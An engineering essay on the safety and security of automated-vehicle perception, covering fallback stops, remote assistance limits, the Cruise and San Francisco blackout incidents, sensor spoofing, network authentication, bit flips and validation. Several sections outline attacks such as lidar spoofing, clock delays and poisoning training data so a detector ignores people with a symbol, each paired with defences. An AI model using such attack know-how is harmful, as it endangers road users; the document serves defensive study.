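The term "minimal risk condition" overstates the safety its definition requires. The SAE J3016 standard, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), requires a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. A May 2026 amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the draft UN rules.

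The danger of stopping in the lane depends mostly on how fast the surrounding traffic is moving. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² must notice a stopped car at least 97 metres away to avoid hitting it. If the car is still moving at 60 km/h, 26 metres is enough. On a motorway, a vehicle that can still drive at reduced speed should usually do so until it reaches an exit or a hard shoulder.

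In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons an automated vehicle may need to stop, from power failure to flash ice. Based on judgment rather than crash data, they rank a motorway shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop and a motorway lane as usually unsafe, with a city lane less critical than a motorway lane. Moving again is also risky, because a damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane or surprise drivers who expect it to stay put. They also suggest narrowing the operational design domain to places where the vehicle can stop at an acceptable risk. A vehicle that can only stop in its lane would then have to avoid a long tunnel without a shoulder, even if it can drive through tunnels well.

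False alarms become a serious problem when they force vehicles to stop. If 3,000 vehicles drive ten hours a day and each stops needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the fleet makes 30 needless stops a day. An attacker can also cause such stops on purpose, perhaps just by aiming a bright light at a camera. This may be easier than faking an obstacle because the attacker only has to make the sensor data look unreliable.

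Such an attacker gains less if the vehicle responds in stages. After an alarm about one modality, it could slow to a speed that its other sensors support, and stop only if those sensors also became unreliable. Because the vehicle keeps moving with a sensor that may be unreliable, this works only if its model can detect pedestrians from the remaining sensors alone. Many models could not do this in the fusion tests.

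### What remote staff can and cannot do

Many operators employ remote assistants, who look at the vehicle's camera images and respond to its queries or suggest a path. They are useful once a vehicle has stopped, but too slow to prevent a crash. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a person might need to connect and understand the scene.

Remote assistants also depend on the equipment that may have failed. Kröger and Brettin point out that an assistant's main source of data is the vehicle's own system, so mud on the cameras can block the assistant's view as well. The radio link can fail too. The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

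Staffing also limits remote help, because each operator serves many vehicles. This is efficient as long as the vehicles need help at different times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. Suppose all 70 serve 800 vehicles in one city and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each vehicle normally requests help once every ten minutes, the operators receive 80 requests a minute and can keep up.

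Suppose a power cut makes every vehicle request help after two minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 140 requests a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets an answer once every 5.7 minutes on average (800 ÷ 140). It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other 3.7. This is a common-cause failure, because one event disables the fallback for the whole fleet even though no vehicle has a fault.

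According to Kröger and Brettin, the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes driving from a minimal risk condition, whereas the EU also accepts the vehicle's self-checks. Human approval protects against self-checks that miss a fault, but a false alarm shared by hundreds of vehicles creates hundreds of requests for approval.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

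On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly. |
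| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h. Its software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over and drags her. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the taxi is already moving. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi to a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres. |

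The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and chose to pull over.

The taxi thus relied on its perception to choose a fallback when that perception was at its worst. The taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, and the software had lost track of her, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was a performance limitation in the sense used earlier. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was in front of or under the taxi, whereas staying put did not require the taxi to know that.

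The only check that helped was the wheel-slip monitor, which was crude. It had no information about a pedestrian, but it ended a manoeuvre that might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a vehicle should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. The wait would have been short here, since staff connected within five seconds. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its vehicles move off quickly.

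Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how it handled collisions. The company said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely for ordinary test driving to reveal. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

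### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some vehicles waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

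In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles. The vehicle drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so not all of them were at dark signals.

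These vehicles blocked emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that a Waymo vehicle delayed by 40 minutes, and two fires where vehicles obstructed crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The same surge had overloaded both the support for the vehicles and the hotline.

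Requests began to exceed normal levels at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended service at 5:55, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. One likely reason is that the vehicles still had to cross dark junctions to park or return to their depots. It is therefore best to suspend service early, while remote staff can still keep up. Stalled vehicles can also block one another. Stanford CIS notes that staff who treat each vehicle separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some vehicles have to move before others can.

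Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His description fits the perception software, which recognized most of the dark signals, but letting the cars wait indefinitely for an answer was also a design decision. A vehicle could instead wait before the junction and, if no answer comes within a set time, take another road or park, provided its perception is good enough for that manoeuvre.

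Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there send requests less often. In the example above, sending a request every ten minutes of driving instead of every two would eliminate the backlog, but a person would check fewer crossings, so more would depend on the vehicle's own decisions. Waymo also told the city that it had trained hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritize problems, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. It declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

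The new software addresses power cuts, but other events can strand many vehicles at once. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo vehicles ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). San Francisco has asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans that expand with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies.

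## How should sensors, computers and software be protected and separated?

Every monitor, checker and fallback described so far depends on data that arrive unaltered and computers that calculate correctly. A lidar reading passes through the sensor's electronics, a cable, a network switch, an AI processor and a brake controller before it affects the brakes. A fault or an attacker can change the data at any of these points, so each needs its own protection.

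### Signals that are hard to fake

A lidar or radar emits its own signal, so it can vary that signal and reject echoes that don't match. A camera cannot do this because it only receives light.

The simplest method is to randomize the timing of lidar pulses. To place a false object at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 billionths of a second, the false points scatter over 15 metres. Sato et al. and Nagata et al. both consider this effective against false objects, but attacks that hide real objects flood the lidar with pulses and don't need precise timing.

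Pulse fingerprinting makes flooding harder, but an attacker can get past it by firing faster. The lidar emits pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes separated by the right interval. A lidar with a range of 200 metres detects echoes for 1.3 millionths of a second after each shot. At 15 million pulses a second, the rate Sato and colleagues used, about 20 false pulses arrive in that time. They form 190 pairs, some of which may have the right interval by chance. At a twenty-fifth of that rate, at most one false pulse arrives, so there is no false pair. The attacking laser overheats if it sustains the higher rate, so the researchers fired it only while the lidar was scanning the target area. This removed more than 96 per cent of the points there.

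Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and Sato and colleagues urge them to strengthen both for security. Eye safety limits how much they can strengthen them, because a fingerprint with twice as many pulses doubles the laser power unless each pulse is weaker, which shortens the range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a lidar chip designed to vary the strength of the pulses as well. For each shot k, the lidar picks a random interval Δt_k and a random ratio r_k between the strengths of the two pulses, such as 5 to 3. It accepts a pair of echoes only if

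|Δt̂ − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r_k| ≤ ε

where Δt̂ and r̂ are the measured values and τ and ε are tolerances. A dark coat weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same. In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, 73 per cent of measurements under attack succeeded with this check and none without it. The researchers applied the check afterwards, to recordings from two scans at different laser strengths, so they have not yet shown it working in real time. It also doesn't stop an attacker who sends back the lidar's own pulses.

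Software could try to detect the attack instead. Sato and colleagues think the random scatter of false points should be easy to recognize. However, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones, and presents a method intended to rebuild the scene from the lidar's raw signal. A good fingerprint can preserve the real echo from a pedestrian, but even a correct alarm would not restore one that is missing.

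Radars emit chirps, which are short sweeps through a range of frequencies. According to *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022), an attacker needs to know a chirp's starting frequency, bandwidth and duration to create a false object, so randomizing these values would make the attack harder. But the bandwidth B determines the smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve, c/(2B). This is 10 centimetres at 1.5 GHz and 1 metre at 150 MHz, so a radar that randomly reduced its bandwidth would sometimes merge a pedestrian with the car behind them.

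*Who is in Control?* (2020) avoids this problem by varying the starting frequency and the phase, but changing the starting frequency requires spare spectrum. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026), which studies accidental interference, notes that frequency hopping does not help when one chirp fills the whole band.

### Cables, networks and power

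MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, a specification for camera links, already protects against accidental errors with a checksum, a counter for lost or repeated frames, and a timeout. These detect a loose connector but not an attacker, who can alter an image and compute a matching checksum. The specification therefore also offers authentication, in which the sender adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes an extension, released in December 2025, that protects the camera's control channel. Without it, an attacker could lengthen the exposure until the image is white, and the camera would still authenticate the frames.

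Similar codes protect messages between the vehicle's computers. The industry's SecOC method adds a code and a freshness counter to each message, so that nobody can forge a message or replay an old one (*CINNAMON*, 2021, explains the format). But SecOC takes more work to configure as the number of signals grows, and carmakers are approaching the limit of what they can maintain by hand, according to *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (Wiemer and Wagner, 2026).

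Wiemer and Wagner, who work at Bosch and its subsidiary ETAS, favour MACsec, which protects all traffic on an Ethernet cable. Each cable has its own key, so someone who takes over a door module can forge traffic only on that module's cable. In 2022 and 2023, thieves stole cars by connecting to exposed wiring and injecting messages into older networks that lack such protection. In the current version of the scheme, however, a key usually lasts as long as the component, and changing it requires new software or a workshop visit.

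Carmakers also divide one physical network into virtual ones so that, for example, the entertainment system cannot send messages to the brakes. These virtual networks still share hardware. In the layout that Wiemer and Wagner describe, a zone controller connects all the devices in one part of the car, whatever their function. If the front camera and front lidar share a zone controller, its failure disconnects both.

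A shared power supply can make a system too unreliable, however reliable its sensors are. Ranjbar and colleagues give a limit of one failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions. A shared power converter that fails once in 100,000 hours would fail 1,000 times as often as the limit allows. A designer who wants two independent channels should therefore give them separate power supplies, zone controllers and switches, even if this means longer cables.

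### A protected clock

Fusion software uses time stamps to match each camera image with a lidar scan. Vehicles usually synchronize their clocks with a protocol called gPTP, which has no built-in authentication. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports that delaying the lidar by one frame cut a fusion model's accuracy at detecting cars (mAP) by up to 88.5 per cent. Delaying the camera by three frames cut a tracking model's accuracy by 73 per cent.

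An attacker can cause such a delay by impersonating the master clock. Authenticated links prevent this if the attacker has no key. Each computer can also reject a sudden jump in the shared time and rely on its own crystal for a while. A crystal that drifts by 50 parts per million is off by 3 milliseconds after a minute, which shifts an object's measured position by only 6 centimetres at 20 m/s.

A compromised sensor unit is harder to deal with, because it can attach false time stamps to real data and authenticate the result with a valid key. Shahriar and colleagues point out that small time shifts cause no obvious contradiction between the sensors. The vehicle could check for them by comparing the data with its own motion. At 20 m/s, a scan that is a tenth of a second older than its time stamp shows every lamp post 2 metres from where it should be. At walking pace the difference is only about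 14 centimetres, but a delay also matters less at that speed.

### What each protection misses

Authentication proves which device sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. If someone puts a printed pattern in front of a working camera, the camera records it correctly and sends an authentic image.

Comparing the sensors may expose the pattern, but the comparison usually runs on the central computer. An attacker who controls that computer can switch the comparison off or delete a detected pedestrian after it. Wiemer and Wagner's design makes the strong assumption that this computer is trustworthy. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research service, describes how Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely entered a commercial car's software and turned its steering wheel.

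| Attack | Varied lidar or radar signals | Authenticated messages | Comparison of sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False scene in front of a camera | No help | No help | Often helps |
| Laser that adds false lidar points | Often help | No help | Often helps |
| Device spliced into a cable | No help | Help | Sometimes helps |
| Sensor unit that sends false time stamps | No help | No help | Helps if the shift is large |
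| Compromised central computer | No help | No help | No help |

The best remedy for the problem in the last row is a safety checker on a separate processor, with its own keys and its own connections to the sensors and brakes. It should also run different software from the central computer, because otherwise the checker may have the same flaw that let the attacker in.

### Bit flips in AI processors

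Radiation, voltage dips and aging can flip single bits in a processor or its memory, and an attacker can cause similar errors by disturbing a chip's voltage or clock. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many vehicle processors use 8-bit integers, where a flip can change the value by at most half its range.

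A flipped bit in an intermediate result affects only one frame, and the tracker can usually compensate for it. Flipped bits in stored weights are more serious because they affect every frame until the software reloads the network.

Error-correcting memory handles most errors in stored data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. It does not protect calculations, so designers can also run two processor cores in lockstep, where both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. A mismatch reveals a fault but not which core is wrong. Lockstep also can't detect a badly trained network, since both cores compute the same wrong answer.

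Duplicating a large AI processor is expensive, so designers often reserve lockstep for the small processor that runs the safety checker. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that fault rates rise as transistors shrink, and that protecting everything in hardware would take too much power, space and time. They recommend dividing the protection among the hardware, the operating system and the application.

Most random faults are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones hard to find. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues injected faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Their tool, DriveFI, used a statistical model to pick combinations of faults and traffic situations that were likely to be dangerous. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. A developer who injects only random faults may wrongly conclude that the system tolerates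 faults.

In 2021, Zitao Chen and colleagues published Ranger, a software defence that needs little extra computation. It records the range of values that parts of a network normally produce and limits any value outside that range, so 10³⁸ might become 10. This made eight networks, including two that steer cars, 3 to 50 times more resilient to such faults. Both studies predate BEVFusion and most of the other fusion models discussed earlier, so developers would have to repeat the experiments on those models.

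### Training data, weights and updates

An attacker can also corrupt the model before it reaches the vehicle. In one route JRC describes, the attacker breaks into the connection between vehicles and manufacturer and adds false data to the training set, and the manufacturer then distributes the corrupted model to the whole fleet. If a thousand poisoned images among a million teach the network to ignore people who carry a certain symbol, its average score will hardly change. The manufacturer should therefore record the source of all training data, limit how much any one vehicle can contribute, and test each model on data that never passed through the fleet.

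Digital signatures protect the finished model. The manufacturer signs the weights and settings, and the vehicle installs only files with a valid signature. Signing the settings matters as much as signing the weights, because raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the system discard most pedestrian detections, even though the network is unchanged. But a signature shows only that the manufacturer approved the file, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid one.

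Files can also change after installation. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) tested a defence in which a small model car repeatedly computed a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its detector's files. The car detected every change. In the run they describe, it detected the change after 0.030 seconds, switched to a backup detector and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. In a driving test, it kept driving after the attack and stopped correctly at a stop sign.

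Perfect detection is unsurprising, since any change to a file changes its hash. The experiment did not test the harder problem of protecting the checking program from an attacker who already controls the computer. The delay in detection also depends on how often the files are checked. With a check every five seconds, one of the intervals tested, a car at 50 km/h could travel 69 metres before a change was detected. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that constant hashing may be impractical in a full-size vehicle and suggest checking only critical files, for example after each update or restart.

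A software update can be dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose a new model makes a serious error once every 100,000 kilometres that the old one didn't make. If the operator installs it immediately on 3,000 vehicles that each drive 300 kilometres a day, the fleet will make about nine such errors on the first day. If the operator installs it on only 100 vehicles for the first ten days, those vehicles will make about three, and the operator will have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one before the wider release. The operator should also update the main system and the safety checker at different times, so that one bad release cannot disable both.

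Vehicles should keep the previous software version so that they can return to it. An attacker could exploit this by reinstalling an old version with a known security flaw, so many devices block any version numbered lower than the current one. The manufacturer can still make the last good version available by signing it again under a higher number, provided it has no known security flaw.

### A threat analysis of one attack

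ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for automotive cybersecurity engineering, gives manufacturers a method for deciding which attacks to defend against. Consider a false lidar object that makes the vehicle brake hard on a motorway:

1. **Damage:** A car behind hits the vehicle and people may die, so the impact is "severe", the highest of four levels.
2. **Attack path:** The attacker may aim a laser from the roadside or take over the lidar's control unit. The false object can be the distant, approaching kind that Zhang and colleagues consider feasible.
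3. **Feasibility:** The manufacturer considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack requires.
4. **Risk:** It combines impact and feasibility into a value from 1 to 5.
5. **Treatment:** It avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk.

The table gives illustrative ratings for three attack paths. The ratings use an assumed scale on which an attack with severe impact has a risk of 4 if its feasibility is medium, 3 if it is low and 2 if it is very low.

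| Attack path | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside laser, lidar with a predictable scan | Medium: custom optics, but a published method | 4 | Replace the lidar |
| Roadside laser, lidar with random timing | Very low: the attacker cannot predict the pulses | 2 | Accept, and follow new research |
| Compromised lidar control unit | Low: requires a software flaw or physical access | 3 | Signed software, and a checker that also uses radar |

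The "medium" rating in the first row is based on tests by Sato and colleagues, who injected about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres into the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h. Before then, a rating of "low" would have been reasonable, because earlier tests involved only stationary or slow-moving vehicles. Manufacturers therefore have to repeat the analysis as attacks improve.

Designers have to analyse attacks that hide real objects as well as attacks that create fake ones. Requiring radar to confirm every lidar object before hard braking would make it easier to hide a real pedestrian.

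### What UN Regulation 155 and European guidance ask for

UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a condition of selling a vehicle in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, but the United States has no such requirement. The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must also assess the risks for each vehicle type, manage those that come from suppliers, test its countermeasures, watch for attacks on vehicles in use and report to the authority at least once a year. Technical choices such as randomized lidar timing are left largely to the manufacturer, so a certificate alone does not show how well a vehicle resists a laser attack. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates.

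The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published recommendations specific to AI with JRC in 2021. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, ask the industry to:

- validate models and data throughout their life, not just once
- secure the whole supply chain, including models trained by other companies
- build security into AI functions from the start
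- prepare for incidents, with exercises and plans for distributing fixes
- train developers, and have automotive, AI and security experts work together.

JRC was more specific about testing in its brief the following year. It criticized official vehicle tests for treating the software as a black box, and expected vehicle rules to change in line with the EU's planned AI law. That law, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply its robustness and cybersecurity requirements directly to approved vehicle types, but it requires the Commission to take them into account in future vehicle rules.

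Attacks on vehicle AI have changed more than the advice on preventing them. In 2021, Dede and colleagues described such attacks as limited to theory and controlled experiments. Later experiments were still controlled but came much closer to real driving. ENISA's five recommendations remain sound, but they concern how companies work, so a manufacturer could follow them all and still choose a lidar with a predictable scan.

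### When security makes the vehicle less safe

Ranjbar and colleagues explain that the extra work of cryptography can overload a small processor and make it miss deadlines for braking or steering messages. A delay of one millisecond hardly matters by itself, since a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 1.4 centimetres in that time. The researchers describe a method called SEDAN that adjusts the protection of each message to its importance and the time available. In tests based on data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met all safety-critical deadlines.

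Intrusion detection has the same problem with false alarms as perception monitoring. INDRA, a system described by Ranjbar and colleagues, detected over 80 per cent of many kinds of attack on a vehicle's network, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. At 100 checks a second, even a rate of 0.5 per cent would produce a false alarm every two seconds. Such a system could record suspicious events for engineers, but it could not be allowed to disconnect components by itself.

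Locking out a sensor that fails authentication can be more dangerous than the attack the lockout is meant to stop. If a workshop replaces a lidar and installs the wrong key, for example, a strict rule makes the vehicle discard all data from a working lidar. The software can keep the vehicle from starting if it detects the problem while the vehicle is parked. But if a key becomes corrupted at 100 km/h, the vehicle needs to slow down and stop, and the lidar may be its best source of information for doing so.

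One compromise is to let unauthenticated data make the vehicle more cautious but never less. The vehicle would brake for a pedestrian whom only the unauthenticated lidar detects, but it would not treat a lane as free just because that lidar shows it empty. An attacker could still cause needless braking, so the vehicle should use such data only until it has stopped. Brakes need a different rule because a brake controller that rejects every command cannot stop the car. If authentication fails, the controller should fall back on its own simple braking program.

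## How can a developer show that the design is safe enough?

A developer who has chosen the sensors, fusion stage, monitors and fallback still has to show that together they prevent crashes. Neither detector scores, which are the easiest evidence to produce, nor road mileage, which impresses outsiders most, is enough to show this. Testing what happens when perception fails can provide some of the missing evidence.

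### Why a good detector score is not enough

The mAP score does not account for the consequences of missing an object. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians. Missing a car parked 70 metres away lowers the detector's recall for cars by 0.1 percentage points, and missing a child 15 metres ahead lowers its recall for pedestrians by the same amount. With ten object classes, either miss lowers mAP by about 0.0001. A new version that finds 30 more distant parked cars but misses 20 more nearby children would therefore raise its mAP by about 0.001.

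The effect of a missed detection depends on how much room the vehicle has to stop. At 50 km/h, the vehicle in the opening example needs 7 metres to react and 14 to brake, and it travels another 14 during ten missed frames. If the pedestrian was 80 metres away at the start, the vehicle still stops 45 metres short, but if the pedestrian was 25 metres away, it hits them at about 42 km/h.

Developers can give nearby objects more weight in the score, but an object's importance also depends on where the vehicle is going. A pedestrian crossing the side street on the left is critical if the vehicle turns left but irrelevant if it goes straight. To find out whether a missed detection matters, the developer has to run the planner on the perception output that contains the miss and see how the vehicle drives.

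### Injecting errors and counting collisions

In an outcome-based test, engineers deliberately introduce an error at one of several points and measure what the vehicle does. Altering the sensor data tests everything downstream, but it requires realistic simulated images, and the results apply only to that set of sensors. Flipping bits in a processor, as DriveFI did, tests the hardware protection. The easiest option is to alter the output of perception, for instance by deleting a car from the object list before the planner reads it.

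Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) took the last approach in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They call any false perception output a hallucination, whatever its cause. Their simulated vehicle starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way approach on that street at up to 54 km/h. The driving simulator OpenDS runs the traffic, and control software in MATLAB picks a gap between the cars and adjusts the vehicle's speed to reach it. A run ends when the vehicle crosses, collides or stops permanently.

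The researchers defined 20 error settings of six types. They combined each setting with five probabilities, from 1 to 50 per cent, and two kinds of persistence. An intermittent error can appear afresh in every 14.5-millisecond cycle of the software. A single random draw at the start of a run determines whether a permanent error lasts for the whole run or never appears. This gave 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. After discarding invalid runs, the researchers had 9,661 with error injection switched on and 8,695 without it, or 18,356 in total.

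About 1 per cent of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The table shows how much each type of error multiplied the odds of a collision.

| Error | What the software did | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one crossing car | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Blind region | Removed every car within a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
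| Angular drift | Rotated all positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom | Added a car that did not exist | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Latency | Delayed the data by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Linear drift | Changed all distances by the same random percentage | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Errors that removed cars caused the most collisions, but the effects varied widely within each type of error. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, more than any type as a whole, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Errors involving the first or second car in the line raised the odds five- or sixfold, while those involving the third car cut them to a quarter of what they were. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences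 to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic, so the ranking could change on another road.

The odds also understate how dangerous an error is once it occurs. When the probability of a permanent error is 1 per cent, 99 runs in 100 contain no error but still count as runs with injection. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18 per cent of the "permanent" runs should have contained an error. When the probability was 50 per cent, the odds of a collision were 8.5 times those without injection.

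A second result in the study is hard to accept. Nascimento and colleagues measured how close the vehicle came to the nearest crossing car. The average was 8.62 metres in runs without injection and 1.73 metres less in runs with permanent-error injection. If only 18 per cent of the injection runs contained an error, the average could fall by at most 1.57 metres, even if the cars touched in every run with an error. Something else probably differed between the two groups, such as the timing of the software when the injection module was on. The collision counts look sounder, because at probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent they did not differ significantly from those without injection, as expected. The researchers recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

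The test used one junction and a deliberately simple controller, and the researchers warn against applying its numbers elsewhere. But a developer can use the same method with the vehicle's real planner and with errors that last as long as they do on recorded drives, and repeat the test after each software change.

An injection test measures how often an error leads to a crash, but not how often the error occurs. The crash rate from perception errors is roughly

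r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + r_k p_k

where r is how often an error of each type occurs and p is the chance that it causes a crash. Suppose a long missed detection occurs once in 10,000 hours and causes a crash 5 per cent of the time. It contributes 5 crashes per million hours. If a phantom occurs once in 100 hours and causes a crash only once in 1,000 cases, it contributes 10. The developer would then gain more from reducing phantoms, although each one is fifty times less dangerous. The error rates have to come from recorded drives, for example through the replay method described earlier.

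### How little mileage can prove

The 3/n limit used earlier to compare fleets assumes that a failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn), and the limit is the rate for which this chance is 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

According to NHTSA, Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was covering about two million miles a week that October. If a particular type of failure had never occurred in those 100 million miles, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 33 million miles. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without such a failure, which would take nearly three years at that pace. A single failure would raise the required distance by almost 60 per cent, because the upper bound on the rate after n miles would rise from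 3/n to 4.7/n.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. If a developer releases new software every six weeks, each version covers only 12 million miles at that pace, and covering that distance without the failure shows only that the failure is rarer than 1 in 4 million miles. Earlier mileage is still relevant if the change was small, but the developer has to argue that it was.

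Rare combinations of circumstances are much harder to validate. Suppose the front camera fails once every 200,000 miles and the vehicle then drives two more miles to a safe place. In 100 million miles, the fleet would have 500 such failures and cover 1,000 miles without the camera. If 2 per cent of those miles were at night in the rain, the fleet would have only 20 miles of driving in that combination of conditions.

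| Driving without a crash | Distance | The crash rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 100 million miles | 1 in 33 million miles |
| Front camera lost | 1,000 miles | 1 in 333 miles |
| Front camera lost, at night in the rain | 20 miles | 1 in 7 miles |

The mileage cannot rule out a crash every seven miles, implausible as that rate is, so developers need other evidence. Engineers can disconnect the camera in 3,000 simulated or staged encounters with pedestrians. If the vehicle hits no pedestrians, the chance of a collision per encounter is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the encounters resemble real ones.

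Mileage is even weaker evidence of safety against attacks. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without meeting a laser attacker has not tested its defences against one, and the future rate of attacks depends on what people decide to do. The developer can only test these defences by commissioning attacks, as Sato and colleagues did with their roadside laser, and measuring how the complete vehicle responds.

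### What the standards ask of perception

Four standards divide up the remaining causes of failure. (Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155.)

| Standard | Subject | What it asks of perception | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Detect or tolerate broken sensors, memory errors and software bugs | How well a working detector must perform |
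| ISO 21448 | Performance limitations | Find the conditions that cause dangerous errors, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Justify the training data, the model and its tests, and keep checking after release | Any required score or miss rate |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Argue, with evidence, that the whole system is safe enough | The technology and the pass mark |

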